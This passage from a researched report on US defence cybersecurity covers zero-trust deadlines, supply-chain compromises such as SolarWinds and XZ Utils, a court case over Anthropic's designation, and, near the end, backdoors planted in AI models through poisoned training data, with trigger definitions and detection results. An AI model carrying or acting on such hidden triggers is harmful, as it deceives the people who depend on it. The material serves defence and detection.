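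| Operational technology, such as power and water controls | 84 outcomes by the end of fiscal 2030 (provisional) | 21 by the end of fiscal 2033 (provisional) |
| Weapon systems | Deadline not yet set | Deadline not yet set |

These deadlines do not fully match the department's own order. The department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) says a July 2025 directive requires at least the target level on all unclassified and classified systems, including operational technology. DefenseScoop describes the 2027 deadline as covering unclassified and secret networks.

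Zero-trust policies are reaching weapons last, although a law passed for fiscal 2022 required them. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found in April that the zero-trust office had not completed policies for weapon systems or operational technology. The office published guidance for operational technology that November. Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the office, told DefenseScoop's conference that this equipment needs different rules because shutting down a water or power control that is under attack would be "a denial of service on yourself". The same objection applies to many weapons. In *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, Bernstein (2026) reported in December that defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware.

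In late 2026 the deadline for information technology still stood, but the evidence on whether the department will meet it is mixed. DISA's own zero-trust system, Thunderdome, was working two years early, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. But Resnick told Defense One (2025) that parts of the department would need "every bit" of the roughly 24 months then remaining. In November 2026, with less than 11 months left, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity and access system. DISA called that capability the "critical first layer" of zero trust, according to Mitchell (2026) in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*.

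Planning has also been uneven. The DoD Inspector General examined plans from 11 of the department's 45 components and found that seven had all the required elements. GAO found that only five of 22 civilian agencies had addressed all the federal guidance it checked. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. Even a component that reaches all 91 outcomes can have a flaw in the software that enforces them.

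### A worked example: the mission-planning laptop

Many aircraft receive their routes, maps and target data from a planning computer, often on a cartridge that a crew member carries to the cockpit. An implant on that computer could reach the aircraft without crossing any network. In a hypothetical squadron, the planning laptop has seven connections.

| Connection | What the squadron does | What can still get through |
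|---|---|---|
| Secret network sends routes, threats and weather to the laptop | Filters it: fixed formats only, through one gateway | False data in the correct format |
| Supplier sends software updates on disc | Filters it: checks the supplier's digital signature and tries the update on a spare laptop | An implant added before the supplier signed the update |
| Other units bring plans on memory sticks | Removes it: units send plans through the gateway | Nothing, if the ports stay blocked |
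| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Removes them: technicians take out the radio hardware | Nothing, unless someone adds a radio |
| Laptop writes the cartridge for the aircraft | Filters it: a second computer checks the contents | Errors that both computers and the crew miss |
| Cartridge brings flight recordings back to the laptop | Removes it: a separate computer reads the recordings | Code hidden in a cartridge that the squadron reuses |
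| Laptop sends fault data to the maintenance office | Removes it: the separate computer sends the data | Nothing through the laptop |

The squadron has removed four connections and filtered three. The changes required two more computers, a spare laptop and extra cartridges, and crews have to wait for the second check before take-off.

False data is the hardest remaining problem. Changing a waypoint's latitude by 0.01 degrees moves it about 1.1 kilometres, but the number is still in the right format and within any reasonable range. If the implant is on the laptop, the screen may show the correct route while the cartridge holds the wrong one. The second computer should therefore run different software and compare the cartridge with an approved copy of the plan that the laptop cannot alter. If the false waypoint came from the secret network, both copies will contain it, and only a person who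 knows what the route should be is likely to notice.

The aircraft's planning port should accept data but not programs, so that a bad cartridge can at worst supply a bad plan. Technicians can load software through a different port that works only on the ground. The squadron can wipe each reused cartridge at a separate station, although code in the cartridge's control chip may survive. Keeping each cartridge with one aircraft would limit how far such code could spread.

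Even then, the squadron has dealt only with the laptop. The aircraft still receives radio messages and navigation signals, and maintenance crews still plug in their own equipment. Each of these connections needs the same treatment, as does the authorised planner, who can write a false route without any implant.

### Does more connection mean more risk?

Laura Brent of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that as the Pentagon connects its sensors and weapons, "you're only as strong as your weakest link". This is the usual argument against adding connections. Kevin Fogarty of the defence contractor Dynetics said that older systems each had their own command and control, so an intruder who got into one could not easily move to others.

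Limiting links helps keep intruders out, but links also carry orders, warnings and security updates, so losing them is dangerous too. A simple calculation shows how adding a second and third link can help or hurt. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of controlling any given link, independently of the others, and can use a link it controls to block a real order or send a false one.

| Design | False order accepted | Real order fails to arrive |
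|---|---|---|
| One link | 5% | 5% |
| Three links; receiver acts on any one | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three links; receiver needs two to agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With three links and no comparison between them, the order almost always arrives, but the adversary has three chances to forge one. Requiring two links to agree makes a blocked order and a forged order each about seven times less likely than with a single link. The added links reduce the risk here, provided they fail separately. If a shared flaw gives the adversary all three links 1% of the time, both figures in the last row rise to about 1.7%. Real systems also authenticate their messages, which makes forging an order much harder than blocking one.

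### The structure of nuclear command networks

For nuclear forces, either a false order or an undelivered one could be catastrophic. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that most writing on the subject overlooks how a network's structure determines what an attacker can do to it. She describes networks as nodes, such as satellites and command posts, and the paths between them. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network of many small nodes with several paths between them can keep working after losing many of those nodes.

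Her second variable is entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share parts of the network. She combines the variables to form four hypotheses about how cyber operations might affect the use of nuclear weapons.

| | Few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, several paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
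| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker is more tempted to use nuclear weapons deliberately when it is confident that disabling one hub would cripple the other side's nuclear forces. Inadvertent use could follow if a state attacked a shared hub to win a conventional war and its opponent mistook the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Accidental use happens when a complicated network produces an error or misunderstanding that leads to nuclear weapons being used without anyone deciding to use them.

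By this argument, some parts of existing forces are more vulnerable than others. Missile warning once depended on a few satellites. It now uses many sensors, so an attack on one has little effect, and software can compare their reports and discard any that doesn't match the rest. But those reports go to central processing hubs, which are more valuable targets than any single sensor. Governments deliberately keep the number of command posts small to prevent unauthorised launches. Schneider considers these posts the hardest cyber targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose.

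This is a serious objection to the idea that every added link weakens a nuclear network. Removing links until everything runs through one well-guarded command post would create the kind of target that might tempt an enemy to strike first. But the objection has two limits. Schneider's example of resilience is the internet's ability to survive the random removal of many nodes, whereas an adversary can choose which nodes to attack, and a network that survives hundreds of random failures can still break up when it loses its few best-connected nodes. Spare routes can also help an attacker, because a route that carries a message around a destroyed relay can carry malicious code around a filter.

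Schneider thinks attacks on data are both more likely and more dangerous than physical or digital destruction, because operators who find a few false reports may stop trusting the whole system, especially if they do not understand the algorithms that process them. Extra sensors help with this problem only if someone can tell which ones are reliable.

She draws her hypotheses from network theory, and there is little evidence for the link to nuclear use. The studies she reviews, which cover past cyber operations, war games and surveys, mostly find that cyber operations do not make crises more violent. Other scholars conclude the opposite, based on theories of nuclear deterrence in which a state may use its weapons early if it fears losing control of them. No publicly known cyberattack has disabled a nuclear power's command network during a crisis, so past cases cannot settle the disagreement.

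Schneider offers two remedies for states worried about a deliberate first strike. One is to build several overlapping nodes for intelligence and command, which is the safest and most expensive option. The other is to keep the efficient hubs and defend them heavily, which is cheaper but relies on defences that nobody can prove will hold. The calculation above supports the first remedy only if the extra nodes are independent. Schneider notes that buying many sensors from one vendor could give them all the same vulnerability.

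## Vet software, hardware and suppliers

Spare sensors and command posts add little protection if they all install the same corrupted update. A supplier is effectively an insider, even if its staff never set foot on a base. Its updates run with administrator rights, its engineers work through approved accounts, and its hardware arrives in expected deliveries. Boundary controls let all of these in because the buyer has already decided to trust them.

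### SolarWinds: nobody checked the finished program

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. In 2019 intruders entered the company's systems, and they later put a tool on the server that compiled Orion. Whenever the tool detected that Orion was being compiled, it swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original, so developers who read the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong.

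SolarWinds signed the tampered version of Orion as its own and began distributing it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The implant lay dormant on each machine for about two weeks before contacting the intruders, who then chose which victims to pursue. The White House later said the victims they went on to compromise included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Pentagon also used Orion, but said at the time that it had found no evidence of a breach of its networks.

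The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. The US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. No one had independently checked whether the program SolarWinds shipped matched the code its developers had written.

### XZ Utils: one volunteer and a patient stranger

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. He agreed, and Jia Tan was soon publishing official releases.

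In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers through SSH, the standard remote-login service. The malicious code was inside compressed test files that a reviewer could not read. The script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public code repository.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later while investigating why his logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few of the stable editions that organisations normally run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. XZ Utils had no second trusted person to review changes, and nobody routinely compared its releases with the public code.

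### Microsoft: escorts who could not judge the work

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they gave instructions to a "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, who entered the commands.

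Escorts were supposed to stop anything harmful, but many had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. An escort who can't judge what a command does checks only who is typing it. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers' instructions but had no real way to tell whether the instructions were malicious.

ProPublica also reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon described escorted access but did not mention engineers in China. Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based teams for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered an outside audit. No compromise through the escorts has become public. The Pentagon had no reviewer who could understand each command and no clear account of where the engineers were.

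### The pagers: nobody traced the factory

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded at almost the same moment. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager operation.

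Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Someone had hidden explosive inside the pagers' battery packs. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, had made them under licence. Hungary's government replied that BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country.

According to press accounts based on Lebanese sources, Hezbollah passed the pagers through airport-style scanners, which found nothing, and kept handing them out even after noticing that the batteries drained faster than expected. The implant was already inside its target, so it did not need to spread, and an incoming message could trigger it. Hezbollah needed to find out who had really built the devices and to take some apart, including the batteries.

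### Which defence would have stopped which case

The verdicts below are judgements with the benefit of hindsight, and they assume that the buyer applied each defence competently.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Digital escorts | Pagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and sourcing checks | No | No | Yes, if they covered where engineers worked | Probably, if the buyer visited the factory |
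| Contractor certification | No | No | No | No |
| Bill of materials | No | No, but it would speed the clean-up | No | No |
| Signature check | No | No | No | No |
| Reproducible build | Yes, from clean source code | Only if builders used the public code | No | No |
| Hardware inspection | No | No | No | Yes, if someone opened a battery |
| Staged updates | Unlikely | Yes, with a five-week wait | No | No |
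| Limits on remote access and outgoing traffic | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

### Ownership and sourcing checks

Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask who owns the supplier, where it makes the product, and who will maintain it. Some answers rule a supplier out by law. Since 2019, for example, US agencies have not been allowed to buy telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

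These checks have to cover suppliers well below the company on the contract. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting F-35 fighters for about a month after learning that a magnet in one component contained an alloy from China. The magnet posed no known security risk, but a supplier several tiers down had broken a sourcing rule on the department's most expensive weapons program without anyone noticing.

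SolarWinds, an American company with ordinary investors, would have passed an ownership check, and XZ Utils had no owner to investigate. Microsoft would also have passed, and only asking about its support staff would have exposed the arrangement in China. A buyer who asked to see BAC Consulting's production line would have found that the firm didn't have one. But a capable intelligence service can build a more convincing front, so passing such checks lowers the risk without removing it.

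### Contractor certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking how contractors protect its unclassified information on their own networks. The middle of its three levels covers firms that hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, and requires them to meet 110 requirements from NIST, the US standards institute.

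*Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) describes the four phases in which the department planned to introduce the scheme. In the first, companies reported their own compliance. From 10 November 2026, outside assessors were to check most firms holding the more sensitive information, about 80,000 of the 220,000 to 300,000 companies in the defence industry. Government-led audits for the most sensitive contracts were due by November 2027, and full coverage by November 2028.

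On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", and set up a task force to review the whole scheme. In the meantime it is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections against the same NIST standard. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the department had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the outside checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

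CMMC would have stopped none of the four compromises. It exempts contracts for purely off-the-shelf products, such as Orion. Jia Tan was not a contractor, and the Pentagon assesses cloud providers like Microsoft under a different scheme. CMMC's requirements protect documents on a contractor's network but do not establish that its product is free of implants. They still help because stolen designs make it easier for an adversary to build an implant that works on a particular weapon.

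### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, usually with each one's name, version and supplier. Modern software reuses so much outside code that a buyer may not otherwise know what it contains. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events, and many organisations spent weeks working out which of their products used it.

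With an SBOM for every system, that search becomes a database query. Staff at a base with 400 systems could have looked up XZ Utils versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 on the day of Freund's announcement and gone straight to the affected machines. They could not have used the SBOMs to detect the compromise beforehand, because the entries would have shown an official XZ Utils release.

An SBOM for Orion would not have helped either, because the backdoor was inside SolarWinds' own code and added no component to the list. An SBOM also goes out of date with every update, and its accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty. Buyers can check it with tools that scan the finished program for known components. Bills of materials for AI systems are harder to compile because they must also cover training data and models.

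### Signed and reproducible builds

A digital signature on an update shows that someone with a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It protects a buyer against an adversary who tampers with the file on its way from the supplier. The SolarWinds attackers altered the update before the company signed it, so customers' computers correctly confirmed that it came from SolarWinds. Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in XZ Utils, was entitled to sign its releases. The makers of Stuxnet signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

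Reproducible builds can reveal tampering that happens while a program is being built, before it is signed. Normally, compiling the same source code twice gives slightly different files, because the compiler inserts details such as the time and the folder name. Engineers can remove those differences so that the same code and tools always produce an identical file. Two teams can then build the program on separate machines and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. If the hashes differ, one of the builds has gone wrong or someone has tampered with it.

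Building the same program on a second machine and comparing the results would very probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because an uncompromised machine would have produced a program without the backdoor. The second machine helps only if it shares no administrators, tools or network with the first. SolarWinds adopted such parallel builds after the attack.

A team that built XZ Utils twice from Jia Tan's release package would have got two identical copies of the backdoor. Building from the public repository would have produced a clean copy, because the repository didn't contain the script that unpacked the backdoor. But release packages of this type often contain extra generated files, so a mismatch with the repository would not have looked suspicious by itself. Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository and hoped that no one would read it closely.

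Few commercial vendors let customers see their source code. A military buyer can instead ask an independent laboratory to do the second build under a confidentiality agreement, or require the vendor to run two separately managed builds and hand over both hashes. Both options cost money, and neither can detect a backdoor that a developer wrote into the source code.

### Inspection of hardware

Hardware inspectors compare a delivered device with a trusted sample or with the maker's drawings. They can weigh it, X-ray it, measure its power use and, for a few units, take it to pieces. The hard part is deciding how many to destroy. If a fraction *p* of a large delivery contains an altered part, and inspectors always recognise one when they open it, the chance of finding at least one in *n* units is

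1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If every unit in a delivery has been altered, inspectors need to open only one to discover it. If 1% have been altered, they have to open 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If an adversary has altered only one device in a delivery of 5,000, opening 299 gives a 6% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well against mass sabotage but poorly against an attack on one commander's radio. Buying anonymously from ordinary stock or assigning devices at random is safer against such a targeted attack, because the adversary cannot predict where an altered unit will end up.

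The formula also assumes that inspectors know what to look for. Hezbollah reportedly scanned its pagers, but a scanner that misses the alteration in one pager will miss the same alteration in the next 5,000. A second method, such as opening a battery, would have been more useful than further scans. Complaints about fast-draining batteries were also a warning. A buyer can check such complaints against the measured performance of a trusted sample.

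Hardware inspection is irrelevant to the three other cases. Inspecting computer chips is also much harder than inspecting batteries, because an altered circuit may be too small to find without specialised microscopes and a reliable copy of the design.

### Staged updates

With staged updates, administrators install a new version on a few machines and watch them for a set time before installing it on more. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because it went to customers everywhere at nearly the same time.

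It is hard to decide how long to wait before installing an update. The XZ backdoor became public 34 days after the first affected release, so anyone who waited five weeks was safe, which is why users of stable Linux editions mostly escaped. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed secret for almost nine months, and a ten-day trial would have ended before it became active. A buyer who delayed every update by nine months would have been exposed to many published flaws instead.

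Equifax went about two months without its patch, so a five-week wait would still have prevented its breach. Other attackers exploit a flaw within days of the patch's release. A sensible rule is to immediately install fixes for flaws that attackers are already using, and to hold routine new versions for several weeks. That rule fails if an adversary disguises an implant as an urgent fix.

Testers can also shorten the wait for an implant to activate by moving the trial machine's clock forward and giving it realistic traffic so that it looks like a real target. An implant set to stay dormant for two weeks may then activate on the second day, though a careful designer can make it check for signs of a test. Testers can also record every outside address the machine tries to contact.

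### Limits on remote maintenance

Suppliers often keep a permanent connection to the equipment they support. A buyer can instead grant access to one system for one job and close it afterwards. The buyer should record each session in a form the supplier cannot alter. For important systems, the buyer can also require the supplier's engineers to submit their commands in advance, so that a qualified person can read them and test them on a copy of the system.

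Under these limits, the digital escort would have run a script that someone competent had already approved, so the engineer's location would have mattered less. The Pentagon would still have had good reason to keep engineers in China away from its systems. Chinese law can compel people to help the state's intelligence services, and even an engineer who cannot issue commands learns how the system works. Checks on individual engineers belong with the rest of personnel security.

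Similar restrictions on traffic would have reduced the damage from SolarWinds. Orion had to reach the machines it monitored, but it had little need to contact unknown addresses on the internet. CISA later told a US senator that blocking the program's outgoing connections would have neutralised the implant, but added that this was not feasible for every agency. With XZ Utils, the attacker needed to reach a computer's login service, so machines that accepted logins only from an internal network would have been much safer. Restricting traffic would not have protected the people carrying the pagers, because the pagers had to receive messages to work.

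Requiring approval for commands slows repair. If a targeting system fails at night and the only person allowed to approve commands is asleep, the unit may be without it until morning. Qualified reviewers are also scarce and expensive, which helps explain why Microsoft relied on escorts with less training.

### Is the paperwork worth it?

The main objection to certification is that "compliance doesn't equal security," as Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She said that a certificate records a contractor's condition on one day, while the threat changes continuously. She also pointed out that CMMC covers data and does not address keeping a production line running under attack.

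The four cases support her. SolarWinds' customers had valid signatures, and Microsoft had a security plan on file. But the suspension keeps the paperwork and removes the person who checks it. In a settlement that the US Justice Department announced in 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million over its cybersecurity claims. It had reported scoring 104 out of 110 against the NIST requirements. A consultant it later hired put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

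One case cannot show how common false scores are. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys with results consistent with that case, but both come from companies that sell products to worried contractors. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that now is the wrong time to loosen the standard. When assessors asked Davies how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal rules, she acknowledged that the department still had to work that out.

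The other objection is that vetting delays equipment and drives small firms away. Davies said that CMMC was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". More than half of about 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments favoured the pause and some reform. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs. In an October 2025 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of contractors felt fully ready for an outside audit. Poireault reports that Dave Schroeder, a national-security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote on LinkedIn that this lack of readiness probably caused the suspension.

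Exempting small firms would be risky, because attackers look for the weakest supplier. Stuxnet's makers went through Iranian contractors, and the thieves who robbed Target came in through a refrigeration company. Some evidence also suggests that firms can bear the cost. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, were still working towards the middle level or already had it. But firms that had given up on defence work would have had little reason to answer the survey.

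The better reply is to reduce what small firms have to protect. Contractors told the Pentagon that its own offices mark documents inconsistently, so companies can't tell which information the rules cover. A machine shop that receives only the drawing it needs, and opens it on the main contractor's secure system, has much less to certify. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes a similar request from a higher-education association for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

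Buyers should also match the effort to the damage a supplier could do. Software that runs with administrator rights on every ship should get a second build and a long trial. These checks are unnecessary for a company that makes brackets, although its copies of the drawings may need protection.

### The power to exclude a supplier

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the head of a US agency bar a supplier judged too dangerous from the agency's information-technology contracts and from its contractors' work for the agency. The federal appeals court in Washington set out the conditions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency head must find in writing that the ban is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply before the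 ban, but the agency can postpone both in an urgent case.

The act defines supply-chain risk broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to spy on users or interfere with how it works. An older law, which applies to the Pentagon's national-security systems, is narrower. It refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

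Exclusion works only against a risk that someone has already recognised. Officials could have kept Microsoft's engineers in China away from Pentagon systems if they had understood the arrangement, but nobody would have excluded SolarWinds before its compromise became public in December 2020.

### The case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The dispute was over contract terms, not an implant. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth wanted every AI contract to allow any lawful use. He gave the company until 27 February to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

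Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The formal designations followed within days. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

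The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier able to change how its product behaves. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's control over Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that the episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

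Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company believed the government was punishing it for its opinions on AI safety.

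Two courts have reached different results under the two laws. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down Anthropic's supply chain risk designation under the older law as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all business with the company. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

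On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. The absence of a kill switch did not decide the case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

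Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained the threats it had in mind.

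The majority was right that a military that depends on a model can lose a capability if the supplier changes it, whatever the supplier's motives. But nearly every software company can change its product through updates, so on this reading the definition covers almost all of them. The main remaining safeguard is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The Pentagon could have tested each version before using it, kept an older version in reserve, or bought a second model for the tasks that Anthropic would not allow. The court accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and uncertainty of examining each use. CCIA, a technology-industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

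On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

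*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work until a court changes the result. Judge Lin's ruling leaves contractors free to use Claude for other customers. To obey both rulings, a contractor has to know which of its products and internal tools rely on Claude, including those it bought from someone else. A bill of materials would show this, though it would not have stopped any of the four compromises.

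## Check AI models and training data for hidden behaviour

A bill of materials lists the AI models in a product, but it doesn't show whether someone tampered with a model before it arrived. The buyer has to check for both ordinary malware in the model's file and hidden behaviour in the model itself.

Some file formats for AI models can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious files of this kind were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Researchers were still finding such files a year later. Scanners can look for this code, and many AI programs have a safe-loading setting that refuses to run it.

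A model backdoor, also called a trojan, usually lies in the model's numerical weights, not in extra code. An attacker typically puts it there by poisoning the training data. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they miss backdoors in the weights.

### A model with two behaviours

Let *f* be a clean model, *g* a backdoored version of it, and *T*(*x*) the input *x* with the attacker's trigger added. The attacker wants two conditions to hold:

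- *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for almost every ordinary input *x*.
- *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *y* for almost every triggered input, where *y* is the answer the attacker has chosen.

A model that meets the first condition passes normal tests. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce *y*. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines backdoors in classifiers similarly. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, where the trigger changes what the agent does.

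Suppose an army buys a classifier that identifies armoured vehicles in drone images. It labels 96% of test images correctly, but a backdoor makes it label any vehicle with a certain painted pattern as a civilian lorry. If one image in a million contains the pattern by chance, a test on 100,000 images has less than a 10% chance of including one, according to the formula for sampling hardware deliveries. If the pattern appears only where the adversary paints it, and the adversary has not yet painted it on anything, the chance is zero. Even if one such image did appear, it would add only one error to about 4,000 ordinary ones.

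A trigger can also be an event. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US research programme on model backdoors, describes a simulation in which testers trained a wheeled robot to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. When other moving objects flanked or tailed the robot in a particular way, it headed for the obstacle instead. An adversary could produce such a trigger in the field without touching the robot's sensors or software.

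### A backdoor in an intrusion detector

Høyheim and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied a small neural network that classifies network traffic records as harmless or malicious. Armed forces have little labelled traffic of their own, so they may have to train such models on public data that an adversary could have altered.

The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of about 1.9 million traffic records and labelled the malicious ones among them as harmless. The trigger was in one field of the record in one experiment and in two fields in another. The table shows the share of malicious records that the network recognised.

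| Trigger | Malicious records tested | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | Without the trigger | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| One field | With the trigger | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two fields | Without the trigger | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two fields | With the trigger | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Even with the trigger present, the unrepaired networks classified nearly 98% of all records correctly, because most of the traffic was harmless and they classified it correctly. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed that the networks were missing almost every attack.

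To find the backdoor, the researchers calculated how much each field had contributed to each "harmless" verdict. They grouped records with similar contributions and compared the smaller group with the larger. The trigger fields stood out because analysts would not normally expect them to determine whether a record was harmless. The researchers removed the connections that gave those fields their influence, which repaired the network without retraining it.

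Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They planted the backdoors themselves, in a network of only about 10,500 weights, and used a single synthetic dataset. Their method needs data that contains the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model may not have. It also can't distinguish a deliberate backdoor from unwanted behaviour that the network learned by accident, so an analyst who knows the subject has to decide which it is.

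### What TrojAI's detectors achieved

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020. Research teams wrote programs that examined a model and estimated how likely it was to contain a backdoor. NIST then ran those programs on models the teams had not seen. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

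The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best results from trigger search, which works backwards from a model to find an input or output that would reveal a backdoor.

| Models tested | Best score in each round |
|---|---|
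| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Models that locate objects in images | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Smaller text models | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

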